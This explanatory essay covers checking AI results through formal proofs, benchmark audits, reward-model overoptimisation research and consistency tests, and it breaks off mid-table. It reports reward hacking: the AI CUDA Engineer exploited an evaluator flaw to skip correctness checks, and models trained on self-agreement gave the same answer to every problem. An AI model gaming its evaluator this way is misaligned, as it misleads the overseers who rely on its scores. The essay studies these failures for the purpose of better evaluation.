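Harmonic's AI system Aristotle proved a formal version of Erdős problem 124 in November 2025. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a discussion that Nguyễn (2025) started, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked for someone who knew the problem to confirm the formal statement before anyone got excited. The statement contained an unintended extra condition that could have made the problem easier, but Aristotle's proof did not use it.

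The collection's main safeguard is that people write and review the statements before anyone tries to prove them. Contributors also add small theorems to test new definitions. A theorem that x² + 3x + 5 has odd coefficients would have exposed the faulty definition at once, because nobody could have proved it. The maintainers regularly use automatic provers to try to prove and disprove the statements. When a prover finds a proof, they reread the statement and most often find a mistake in it.

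A formal statement written before a result is announced can also serve as a neutral test of that result. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, used the collection's formal statement with only technical changes, so OpenAI could not have shaped the question to fit its answer. Readers still have to check which question the proof answered, because the official prize problem offers four alternatives and OpenAI proved the two in which an outside force acts on the fluid. The proof does not show whether a fluid can break down without such a force.

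Some problems require an answer as well as a proof, which creates another loophole. A system asked which numbers have a certain property can reply "the numbers that have that property" and prove that this is correct. *Formal Conjectures* leaves it to people to judge whether an answer is mathematically meaningful.

### What people had to read for the 9/4 result

A formal proof can greatly reduce how much people have to read. The standard method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices (grids of numbers) takes about n³ operations. The matrix multiplication exponent is the lowest power of n that any method can get arbitrarily close to. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a 111-page AI-generated proof that this exponent is exactly 9/4. Doubling n therefore multiplies the work by about 4.8 at best, compared with 8 for the standard method.

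In October, OpenAI had published a method that reaches 9/4, and several mathematicians soon re-proved that it does. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) also explains the method. The November paper adds the claim that no method can do better. Nobody could confirm this by trying every method, because there are infinitely many.

Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, read the formal statement and found it short and clear. It defines a program as a series of additions, subtractions and multiplications, each counted as one unit. Its outputs must equal the entries of the matrix product as exact polynomial identities. The exponent is the lowest growth rate such programs can achieve, and the theorem is that it equals 9/4 over every field (a number system with the usual arithmetic).

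Each of these choices affects what the theorem means. For example, in the field that contains only 0 and 1, x² and x are different polynomials but have the same value for every x. A definition that compared only values would therefore accept programs that this one rejects.

The paper's main theorem also goes further than the formal one by covering programs that use division and by giving a minimum of n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for every matrix size n. Leaving division out of the formal theorem matters little for the exponent, because Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that allowing division does not change the exponent over infinite fields. The exact minimum has no formal proof, so mathematicians have to check the paper's argument for it by reading it.

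People checking the result do not have to read the formal proof itself. By 5 December, Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) had reported a fresh build of the proof's 592 files, about 258,000 lines in all. Two separately written kernels accepted the proof, with no gaps and no extra axioms. A false proof would have passed only if both kernels had similar bugs.

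The audit also dealt with a less obvious gap, between a theorem that Lean had checked and a consequence that was derived only in prose. The theorem, part of OpenAI's proof, gives a minimum size for certain networks that test whether all the items in a list are different. The computer scientists Or Zamir and Ryan Williams pointed out that it implies a result about ordinary logic circuits, in an area where progress had long been stuck. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, nobody at OpenAI had noticed its importance.

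Go Check Yourself formally proved that step, then proved that circuits for this task exist in the formal model. The second proof was needed because a theorem that every such circuit must be large would be trivially true if no such circuits existed, as with the odd polynomials.

The same division of labour applies to other releases. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents ten results that the company's model also formalised. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that checking the translation means reading 12 formal statements instead of 249 pages.

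### Tests cover only some inputs

A proof about a program can cover every possible input, while a test suite covers only the inputs somebody chose. If a program fails on one input in 1,000, 1,000 random tests will miss the fault about 37% of the time. The risk is greater when an AI system uses the test suite as its objective, because the system keeps any program that passes, even one that works only on the tested inputs.

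Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, uses language models to propose changes to a program. An automatic evaluator runs and scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. How far anyone can trust the result depends on the evaluator.

The check for one of AlphaEvolve's best-known results is as good as a proof. Strassen's 1969 method multiplies two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice handles four-by-four matrices with 49. AlphaEvolve found a way to do it with 48 when the entries are complex numbers, as a member of the Lean community (2025) reported when the system came out. Anyone can check the method for every pair of matrices at once by expanding it into 16 large polynomials, one for each entry of the product, and confirming that they all reduce to zero. Another member of the Lean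 community did the expansion and noted that algebra software simplifies the polynomials in a few seconds. An attempt in Lean got stuck because the command for simplifying polynomials did not apply the rule i² = −1.

Google DeepMind also reported that AlphaEvolve had improved the scheduling of work in data centres. An evaluator can only score a schedule on particular workloads, because there is no mathematical identity that would prove the schedule is good. Next month's workloads may be different.

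Most open problems in mathematics do not suit this kind of search either, because they ask for a proof of a general statement rather than an object that a program can score. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests AI systems on open problems, gives this as one reason for requiring formal proofs. It adds that even when a problem does ask for a checkable object, automatic evaluators sometimes accept wrong answers and reject correct ones.

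### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Japanese start-up Sakana AI announced a system that writes faster code for graphics processors. The short programs that run on these chips are called kernels, but they are unrelated to Lean's kernel. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) gives the system's results on KernelBench, a benchmark of 250 tasks. Each task supplies a reference program, and the system had to write a faster one that gives the same output. The paper reports that the system matched or beat the reference on 186 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52 times on those tasks and speedups of 50 times or more on a few.

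An outside user who tested the programs found that some had never passed a correctness check. The system had found a flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory, which let it skip the comparison with the reference output in a small percentage of cases. It had been searching for programs that the evaluator scored as correct and fast, and these programs met that objective. In a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the company apologised, said the system could also exploit flaws in the benchmark's tasks, and promised a revision.

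In the September revision, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran an improved system on 200 of the tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13 times. When they removed the nearly 90 flawed tasks, the average fell to 1.49 times.

The flawed tasks gave misleading results in different ways. In some, the reference program did a lot of unnecessary work. One program ran 51 times faster than its reference, which did not use a well-known shortcut. The faster program's output may have been entirely correct, but the speedup mostly shows how slow the reference was, as with the weak rivals in chip placement.

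In other tasks, the correct output hardly depended on the input. One task's calculation included a step that always gives 1, whatever its input, and a program that replaced the step with 1 ran 124 times faster than the reference. The program's answer is right for the task as written, though Lange and colleagues call this cheating. The mistake was in the task, much as it was in the wording of Erdős problem 728.

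They therefore removed tasks whose outputs barely changed when the inputs did. They also removed tasks whose outputs all lay between −0.01 and 0.01, because a program that always returns zero would pass them if the evaluator tolerates errors of 0.01. They also used a language model to help identify wasteful reference programs.

Filtering alone would not catch a program that works only for the tested input sizes. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) describes generated programs that passed the benchmark but silently failed on other inputs they were supposed to handle. Lange and colleagues' new benchmark therefore tests each program with several input sizes and starting values. It also measures running time in more than one way. To save computing time, Lange and colleagues had language models look for errors before each test. These models were right only 73 to 82% of the time, so every program still had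 to pass the tests on a real processor.

On the new benchmark, the system's programs ran up to 2.5 times as fast as the reference. Lange and colleagues then timed some of them on input sizes the system had not optimised for. Programs for two simple operations lost some of their speed advantage, while one for a larger block of a neural network kept it. An engineer should therefore time such a program on the sizes that will occur in practice, even after it has passed every correctness test.

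## Why can a score that tracks quality fail once it is optimised?

Generating many candidates and keeping the one with the best score is bound to improve the score. How much this improves the true quality depends on how closely the score and the quality agree, and there is an exact formula for one simple case.

Measure score and quality in standard deviations from their averages. Suppose the two are jointly normal, which means that each follows a bell curve and that a graph of one against the other is an oval cloud of points. If their correlation is r, a candidate with score s has an expected quality of r × s. Someone who draws n candidates at random and picks the highest score can therefore expect

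gain in quality = r × (expected maximum of n draws from a bell curve)

For n = 30, the expected maximum is about 2.04 standard deviations.

| Candidates | Expected best score | Gain in quality if r = 0.9 | Gain in quality if r = 0.14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.12 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 1.84 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.92 | 0.45 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 4.38 | 0.68 |

The low correlation is realistic. Cheng and colleagues found a Kendall rank correlation of τ = 0.09 between placement cost and total timing violation. For jointly normal quantities, r = sin(π × τ / 2), so this corresponds to r = 0.14. Picking the best of a million candidates with a score that weak gains less than picking the best of three with a score whose correlation is 0.9.

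### Telling good from bad, and best from good

The formula requires the correlation between score and quality among the candidates the system chooses between. Developers often measure it on a wider mix that includes many poor outputs. The correlation tends to be lower among only the good outputs, an effect statisticians call range restriction.

Suppose half of a system's outputs are broken and half work. The broken ones average −1 on both score and quality, the working ones average +1, and both quantities vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 0.5. Within each group, score and quality are unrelated. The overall correlation is still 0.8, because the score separates the groups well. The formula predicts that the highest-scoring of 30 outputs will be 1.63 standard deviations better than average in quality. The true figure is 0.89, which is the average of the working group, and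 picking the highest-scoring of 3,000 gains nothing more.

A score can still work even if it correlates less with quality among the highest-scoring outputs. If score and quality are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.7, the correlation among the top-scoring tenth of outputs is only about 0.37. Each extra point of score still predicts the same average increase in quality, and the correlation is lower only because the scores in that group vary less.

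*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines how errors in scoring the best answers affect the training of language models. Developers often train these models against a reward model, a program that scores answers as a stand-in for human preferences. The researchers calculated that a reward model that ranks the top 10% of answers correctly guides moderate amounts of training almost as well as a perfect one, even if it misgrades the rest, as long as it scores none of them above the top group. A reward model that puts the best answers in the wrong order can look acceptable at first, but the results collapse as training continues.

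They then trained a model using rubrics, lists of weighted criteria written by another language model, GPT-4.1. On finance questions, the trained model beat a comparison model 39.1% of the time when GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics using a pair of good answers, 42.2% with a pair of excellent answers, and 49.6% with four varied pairs of excellent answers. GPT-4.1 also judged these contests, so part of the gain may reflect its own preferences. On a finance benchmark with criteria from human experts, the score rose less, from 0.269 with the good pair to 0.302 with the four varied pairs.

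### Four forms of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimising a measure can stop it from tracking a goal.

In the regressional form of Goodhart's law, the measure equals the goal plus some noise, so selecting for a high score also selects for noise that happened to raise it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidate is unlikely to be the best player.

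In the extremal form, selection reaches a range where the old relationship between score and quality no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Someone who has learned on ordinary days how much damage to expect at each reading will then underestimate the damage in a violent storm.

The causal form occurs when someone changes the measure without affecting the goal. A teacher who alters the grades in the register raises the average, but the pupils have learned nothing more. Similarly, some weather models blur their forecasts to reduce squared error.

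The adversarial form involves someone else with different aims. In a story from colonial India that may not be true, the British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it.

Regressional error alone is fairly harmless if it is normally distributed. When the noise varies as much as the quality does, each extra point of score brings half a point of quality on average. The option with the highest score will be worse than its score suggests, but it is still the best choice available.

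### When more optimisation does harm

Further selection lowers true quality only if higher-scoring candidates are worse on average within the range of scores that the search reaches. A scorer can be inaccurate without causing this. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a scorer that is off by the same amount on every output still ranks the outputs perfectly.

A rare flaw in the scorer is enough to cause this failure. Suppose scores correlate 0.8 with quality for 99% of outputs, but the other 1% exploit a mistake in the scorer and outscore everything else despite having a quality of −2. Choosing the highest-scoring of n candidates then gives a good output only if none of them exploits the mistake.

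| Candidates | Chance that none exploits the mistake | Expected quality of the selected output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | −0.02 |
| 10 | 90% | 0.92 |
| 30 | 74% | 0.69 |
| 100 | 37% | −0.53 |
| 1,000 | Almost 0 | −2.00 |

Quality peaks at around 12 candidates, while the winning candidate's score keeps rising. A developer who validates the scorer on 30 random outputs has a 74% chance of seeing no sign of the mistake.

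### The curve that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed far more human judgements of quality than they could afford, so they treated the judgements of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict which of two answers the gold model rated higher. They then optimised answers against the smaller models and checked the results with the gold model.

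They did this in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. In reinforcement learning, training adjusts the language model itself to earn higher scores. To measure the amount of optimisation, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the probabilities of the possible answers have moved from those of the original model. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gold score follows

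best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. In the best-of-n curve, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their scores could be optimised further before the gold score began to fall.

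Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the extremal form, because normally distributed regressional error cannot make the gold score fall. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

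### Rare but enormous errors

A scorer's largest errors can matter more than its typical ones. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish two forms of Goodhart's law in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. In the weak form, over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, and in the strong form it is harmful. They prove that which form applies depends on how often very large errors occur.

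*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses the case where the score is quality plus an error. It calls an error heavy-tailed if the chance of a very large value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose quality follows a bell curve and the chance of an error above x is 1/x³. The chance of an error above 10 is 1 in 1,000, while the chance of quality and error both being above 5 is about 1 in 400 million. Almost every output that scores above 10 therefore has ordinary quality and a huge error.

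Kwa and colleagues proved that if a score's error is heavy-tailed and independent of quality, the average quality of the selected outputs falls back towards the average for all outputs as the required score rises. If the error is independent but has sufficiently light tails, and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the selected outputs rises without limit.

Developers often penalise KL divergence from the starting model during training, hoping that a model which stays close to it cannot exploit the scorer much. This can fail when the scorer's error is heavy-tailed. A model can give its usual answers almost every time and, very rarely, an answer whose score is far too high. Its average score can then be arbitrarily high, with almost no divergence and no gain in quality. In one demonstration, researchers added a heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the" to a reward. The model ended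 up repeating the word, and its reward passed a billion. The researchers note that capping the reward would have prevented this.

When they examined two open reward models, the scores mostly looked light-tailed. That seems reassuring, but it doesn't explain why quality fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues suspect that a scorer's errors depend on quality. They give the example of a scorer that is exact about very good and very bad outputs but erratic about those within one standard deviation of the average. Its errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, yet the highest scores go almost entirely to middling outputs that got lucky. (The paper says the average quality of these winners tends to 0. It actually tends to 1, but it still cannot keep rising with the score.)

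### Findings from 2025 and 2026

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) calls the rise and fall in quality inevitable for a broad class of methods that includes best-of-n. This holds only under certain conditions, and according to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, the same analysis also allows quality to improve steadily, decline immediately, or decline and then improve.

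Training on written criteria does not prevent the problem. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model trained with medical rubrics improved on a separate set of health questions until about step 240, when its gold score reached 31.2%. By step 600, the score it was trained to raise had reached 72%, 44 points above the gold score, which implies a gold score of about 28%. In a similar test on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

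A legal-reasoning model in *Better Call Reward* (2026) got worse almost from the start of training. Its accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45, while its reward rose. Its measured KL divergence was still below 0.01, so a limit on divergence would have had to be extremely tight to help. By the end, accuracy on a larger test had fallen by 43 percentage points, and the answers were longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

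Average quality can also rise while a particular fault gets worse. *CriticHack* (2026) reports this in simulated robot training, where robots succeeded more often but one kind of failure also became more common. Someone watching only for a drop in the success rate would have missed it.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much more optimisation a reward model can support if it learns from more data. They repeated the 2022 set-up with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. In their theory, the gain in true quality can be at most

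σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of true quality, K the permitted KL divergence, M the number of comparisons and p the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the theory assumes that they reveal nothing about any others. The best anyone can do is therefore to pick the best relevant answer among those 2M, which leads back to the expected maximum of a number of draws from a bell curve.

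Extra data therefore helps surprisingly little. Increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the square root of log M by only about 40%. Real reward models generalise to answers they have not seen, but the peak gold scores still followed the predicted curve closely. For the smallest reward models, a curve based on log M fitted about as well, so those results do not establish the curve's exact shape.

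### Limits of these models

Real errors are rarely normally distributed, so the 0.29 for chip timing is only a rough guide. The gold models are also a simplification, because they may differ from what people want. Gao and colleagues say their experiments leave out this source of error.

The selection formula also assumes that the candidates come from a fixed supply. A system that learns from its scores can change that supply, and outputs that exploit a scoring mistake may grow from 1% of the total to nearly all. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes an experiment by Wahi (2026) in which changing a model's instructions raised a score for its explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model was copying the expected wording, and it identified defects no more precisely than before. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a scorer deliberately, and warned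 that their curves might not hold for models that could.

Even with a reliable curve, developers cannot tell when to stop optimising unless they can measure true quality. Aouad and colleagues chose the best n for each reward model by looking at the gold scores. Developers without gold scores or a similar measurement see only the reward model's score, which keeps rising.

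## Which tests work when there is no reference answer?

Developers can sometimes show that an answer is wrong even when they cannot measure how good it is. One way is to ask a system several related questions and look for answers that cannot all be true.

The computer scientist Tsong Yueh Chen and two colleagues proposed metamorphic testing in 1998 for programs whose outputs have no practical way of being checked directly. The tester changes an input in a known way and checks that the output changes, or stays the same, as it should. For example, the sine of x always equals the sine of π − x. Suppose a program approximates the sine as x − x³/6 + x⁵/120. It returns 0.945 for x = 1.234 and 0.961 for π − 1.234, which is about 1.908. The two outputs should be equal, so the tester can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing the sine of either number.

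A program that returns twice the sine still passes the first test, because both outputs double. A second relation catches this fault, because the squares of sin x and sin(π/2 − x) must add up to 1, and here they add up to 4. But a program that returns the sine with the wrong sign passes both tests and is wrong for almost every input. *Bug or not Bug?* (2023) notes that testers choose these relations by hand, which takes a deep understanding of the program, and that a program that violates none of them may still have faults.

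### Chess positions, forecasts and bail

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applied the idea to AI systems whose individual answers people cannot grade. The first was Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any person. It rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), and a human player cannot say what the rating ought to be. But some changes to the position should not affect the rating. Rotating the board makes no difference to the game if there are no pawns or castling, and neither does playing the only legal move.

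| Change to the position | Positions tested | Rating differs by more than 0.05 | Rating differs by more than 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% |
| Playing the move that Leela recommends | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% |
| Swapping White's and Black's positions | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |

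The first row is high partly because the researchers tried seven rotations or reflections of each position and recorded the largest difference, so each position had several chances to fail.

Large failures were rare but could be serious. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. Its estimate fell to 0% after that move, which gave White a chance to checkmate. Letting Leela search eight times as many positions reduced the failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. A genetic algorithm designed to look for failures found up to nine times as many large ones as random sampling did, so a low failure rate depends partly on how thoroughly the tester searched.

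For forecasting, they asked two OpenAI models about events whose outcomes nobody could check yet, and counted a violation as strong if it exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation have probabilities that add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question does not change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Forecasts for successive years move in the only possible direction, as with sports records | 42.0% | 16.0% |
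| Bayes' rule: P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 improved least on the Bayes' rule check, which Fluri and colleagues take as a sign that complicated checks may stay useful as models improve. However, the checks are not scored on the same scale. The Bayes' rule measure takes a square root, so a gap of 0.04 between the two products counts as a strong violation, while the negation check allows a gap of 0.2.

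The legal tests covered bail and human rights. GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, and the researchers then made each suspect's criminal record better or worse. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail at first but no longer refused it when the record was made worse. A separate model predicted whether a case involved a human rights violation. Rewording one fact at random seldom changed its prediction, but when the researchers reworded the fact the model weighted most heavily, half of its "no violation" predictions flipped.

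### A bet against the forecaster

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.6 and its negation 0.5, and will trade tickets at those prices. A bettor can sell the forecaster one ticket that pays $1 if the event happens for 60 cents, and one that pays $1 if it doesn't for 50 cents. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the bettor keeps 10 cents either way. The forecaster must have made a mistake, but we can't tell from the bet which probability is wrong, or whether both are. The true probabilities could be 0.6 and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5, or 0.1 and 0.9.

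Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned this guaranteed profit into a measure of inconsistency. At fixed prices a bettor could repeat the trade without limit, so they assume a market whose prices move as the bettor trades. If p is the forecast for the event and q the forecast for its negation, the largest guaranteed profit is

−2 × ln(√(p × (1 − q)) + √((1 − p) × q))

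Forecasts of 0.6 and 0.5 score about 0.01, which the researchers chose as the threshold for failing a check. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of 1 by 0.1, but they score 0.057. The first of these implies an 11% chance that the event won't happen and the second a 1% chance, which is a much bigger disagreement than one between 40% and 50%.

### Did consistent forecasters turn out to be right?

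Paleka and colleagues tested this on 242 questions from forecasting websites and 1,000 based on news articles. The answers had become known by August 2024, after the models' training data ended. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, so a positive correlation between inconsistency and Brier score means more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

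| Measure | Correlation with Brier score, website questions | Correlation with Brier score, news questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability check | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Negation check | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Error rate on a general-knowledge exam | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The last row suggests that much of the link exists because stronger models are better at both. A second measure of inconsistency, based on statistical noise instead of betting, had higher correlations over all ten checks, at 0.85 and 0.66. The study compared only a few forecasters with each other, so it does not show that a single forecast is more likely to be right because it passes the checks.

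The conditional check requires that the probability of P, multiplied by the probability of Q given P, equal the probability of both P and Q. It may be more informative than the negation check because it is harder to pass by accident. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes the negation check but fails the conditional check, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

Newer models have done well on some simple checks. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most of the models it tested were excellent at two checks that compare the probabilities of different outcomes of the same event. Contradictions are still common when a model gets each question separately. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1, with access to news search, on questions from the spring and summer of 2026. The model's probabilities for an event and its negation should have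 added up to 100%, but the root-mean-square gap was about 22 percentage points.

### Planted problems

An examiner can also hide problems with known answers among the real ones. Physicists did this with gravitational-wave detectors, which measure tiny distortions of space from events such as the merger of two dense stars. *All-sky search for gravitational-wave bursts in the first joint LIGO-GEO-Virgo run* (2010) describes a "blind injection challenge", in which a few people secretly moved the detectors' mirrors as a passing wave would. The number of fake signals could be zero, so the analysts could not assume that a strong candidate was fake, or that there was anything to find.

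On 16 September 2010, the analysts found a strong candidate for a gravitational-wave signal. They correctly identified it as a probable signal, and *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (2011) reports that they completed their analysis before learning that it had been deliberately planted in the data.

An earlier fake signal had exposed a weakness in how the search rejected bad data. According to *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence in LIGO and Virgo* (2010), the signal arrived while the ground near one detector was shaking. A rule for rejecting bad data removed that period, so the signal was missing from the final list of candidates. The organisers revealed the details before the analysts had gone back to look for strong candidates among the rejected data, so nobody knows whether they would have found it unaided.

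Planted problems can also give a rough estimate of what a search has missed. Suppose an examiner plants 50 faults in a program, and a testing tool finds 40 of them along with 20 real ones. If the real faults are as easy to find as the planted ones, the tool has found 80% of the real faults, and about five remain. That assumption is the method's weak point, because examiners can plant only the kinds of fault they can think of, and the real ones may be subtler.

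### When agreement is evidence

The 2010 candidate, a planted signal, was convincing partly because it appeared in two detectors thousands of kilometres apart, too far for a passing lorry to shake both. Unrelated disturbances can still coincide by chance. Analysts estimate how often this happens by shifting one detector's record in time, so that any remaining match must be accidental. The candidate was louder than every accidental match in the same mass range during the whole run.

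Agreement between AI systems is harder to interpret, because their errors may have a common cause. Suppose two systems each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent and they choose among the wrong options at random, they agree on the right answer 64% of the time and on a wrong one 1.3% of the time, so an answer they agree on is 98% likely to be right. Now suppose both fail on the same 15% of questions and choose the same wrong option on 60% of those. They agree on the right answer 75% of the time and on a wrong one 9% of the time, so an answer they agree on is only 89% likely to be right.

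In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of this, since two good models would both be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer.

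Adding models does not necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but there was no way to tell which from the vote. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

Agreement among one model's repeated answers is even weaker evidence that the answer is correct. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed tests in which models answered each question 50 times. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the graduate-level science questions, and that answer was wrong on 48% of those questions. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached this level of agreement on fewer questions, and its majority answer was wrong on 36% of them.

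Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when the methods can fail in different ways. AlphaFold predicted the structure of Af1503 from the protein's sequence, while the X-ray data that supported the prediction came from a crystal. By contrast, the AI weather models trained on ERA5 could all have learned the same error from it, even if their designs differ.

### Training a system to be consistent

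Passing a consistency check becomes weaker evidence once developers optimise a system to pass it. Fluri and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. Strong violations of the negation check fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but violations of the rewording check rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. That rise is five questions out of 104 and may be due to chance, but there was no sign that the improvement carried over to the rewording check.

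Paleka and colleagues got a similar result when they replaced a model's forecasts with the consistent prices that a bettor would trade towards. The new forecasts were more consistent on the checks used to adjust them, but they were not reliably more consistent on other checks or more accurate.

A contradiction between forecasts does not show which one to change. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a candidate with a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%, which is impossible. Setting both to 45% removes the contradiction, but if the true chances are 40% and 30%, it makes the correct first forecast wrong. When the researchers asked GPT-5.1 to reconcile its own forecasts, it removed every contradiction, but its Brier score got 4% worse.

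They had more success with a smaller model that read the reasoning behind each set of related forecasts. They trained it to be accurate on events with known outcomes, to be consistent, and to stay close to the original forecasts. Its Brier score improved by 9.3%, and measures of inconsistency fell by 82 to 90%. But when they dropped the consistency goal, the Brier score improved by about as much, 9.7%. Without the written reasoning, the model became nearly as consistent as it did with it, but its Brier score improved by only 2.7%. The gain in accuracy therefore came mostly from the known outcomes and the reasoning, while the consistency goal mainly made the forecasts easier to use together.

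Rewarding a model only for agreement among its own answers can eventually make it less accurate. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each mathematics problem 32 times and rewarded the answers that matched the most common one. At first the model improved about as fast as one trained on the correct answers, and at its peak it was roughly twice as accurate as before training. On one set of problems, its accuracy began to fall after 400 to 600 training steps because it had learned to give the same final answer to every problem, which guarantees perfect agreement.

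*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model answering science questions. The model correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, but gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel, and received full reward both times.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) tested several methods that reward a model using only its own outputs. Performance rose and then fell with every method, and only the timing differed. Researchers have tried to delay the fall with safeguards such as rewarding agreement across related questions or intervening when correct answers start to disappear from the vote among the model's answers. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) says such safeguards reduce the problem, but the reward still depends on the model's own answers. Shafayat and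 colleagues suggest stopping training before the fall, which requires a small set of problems with known answers to show when accuracy has peaked.

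## How can people set goals for AI work that no measurement will settle?

Suppose an AI company asks its best model whether a method of detecting deception will still work on a much more capable system that nobody has built. Consistency checks might expose a contradiction in the model's report, but nobody can compare its conclusion with the right answer. Companies want this kind of work because they hope to automate research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Advice about policies whose effects take decades to appear is hard to judge for similar reasons.

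*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on what is correct, from fuzzy ones, where reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as telling whether a photograph shows a bus, even though few people could write down a rule for it. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Their main example is combining many experiments into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model is not pursuing a hidden objective. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods of supervising AI work that people cannot reliably judge unaided.

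### What weather forecasters have and safety researchers lack

Four conditions helped scientific fields to correct their tests, and they hold only in part for this kind of work.

| Condition | Weather forecasts | Proposals for safety research | Advice about the distant future |
|---|---|---|---|
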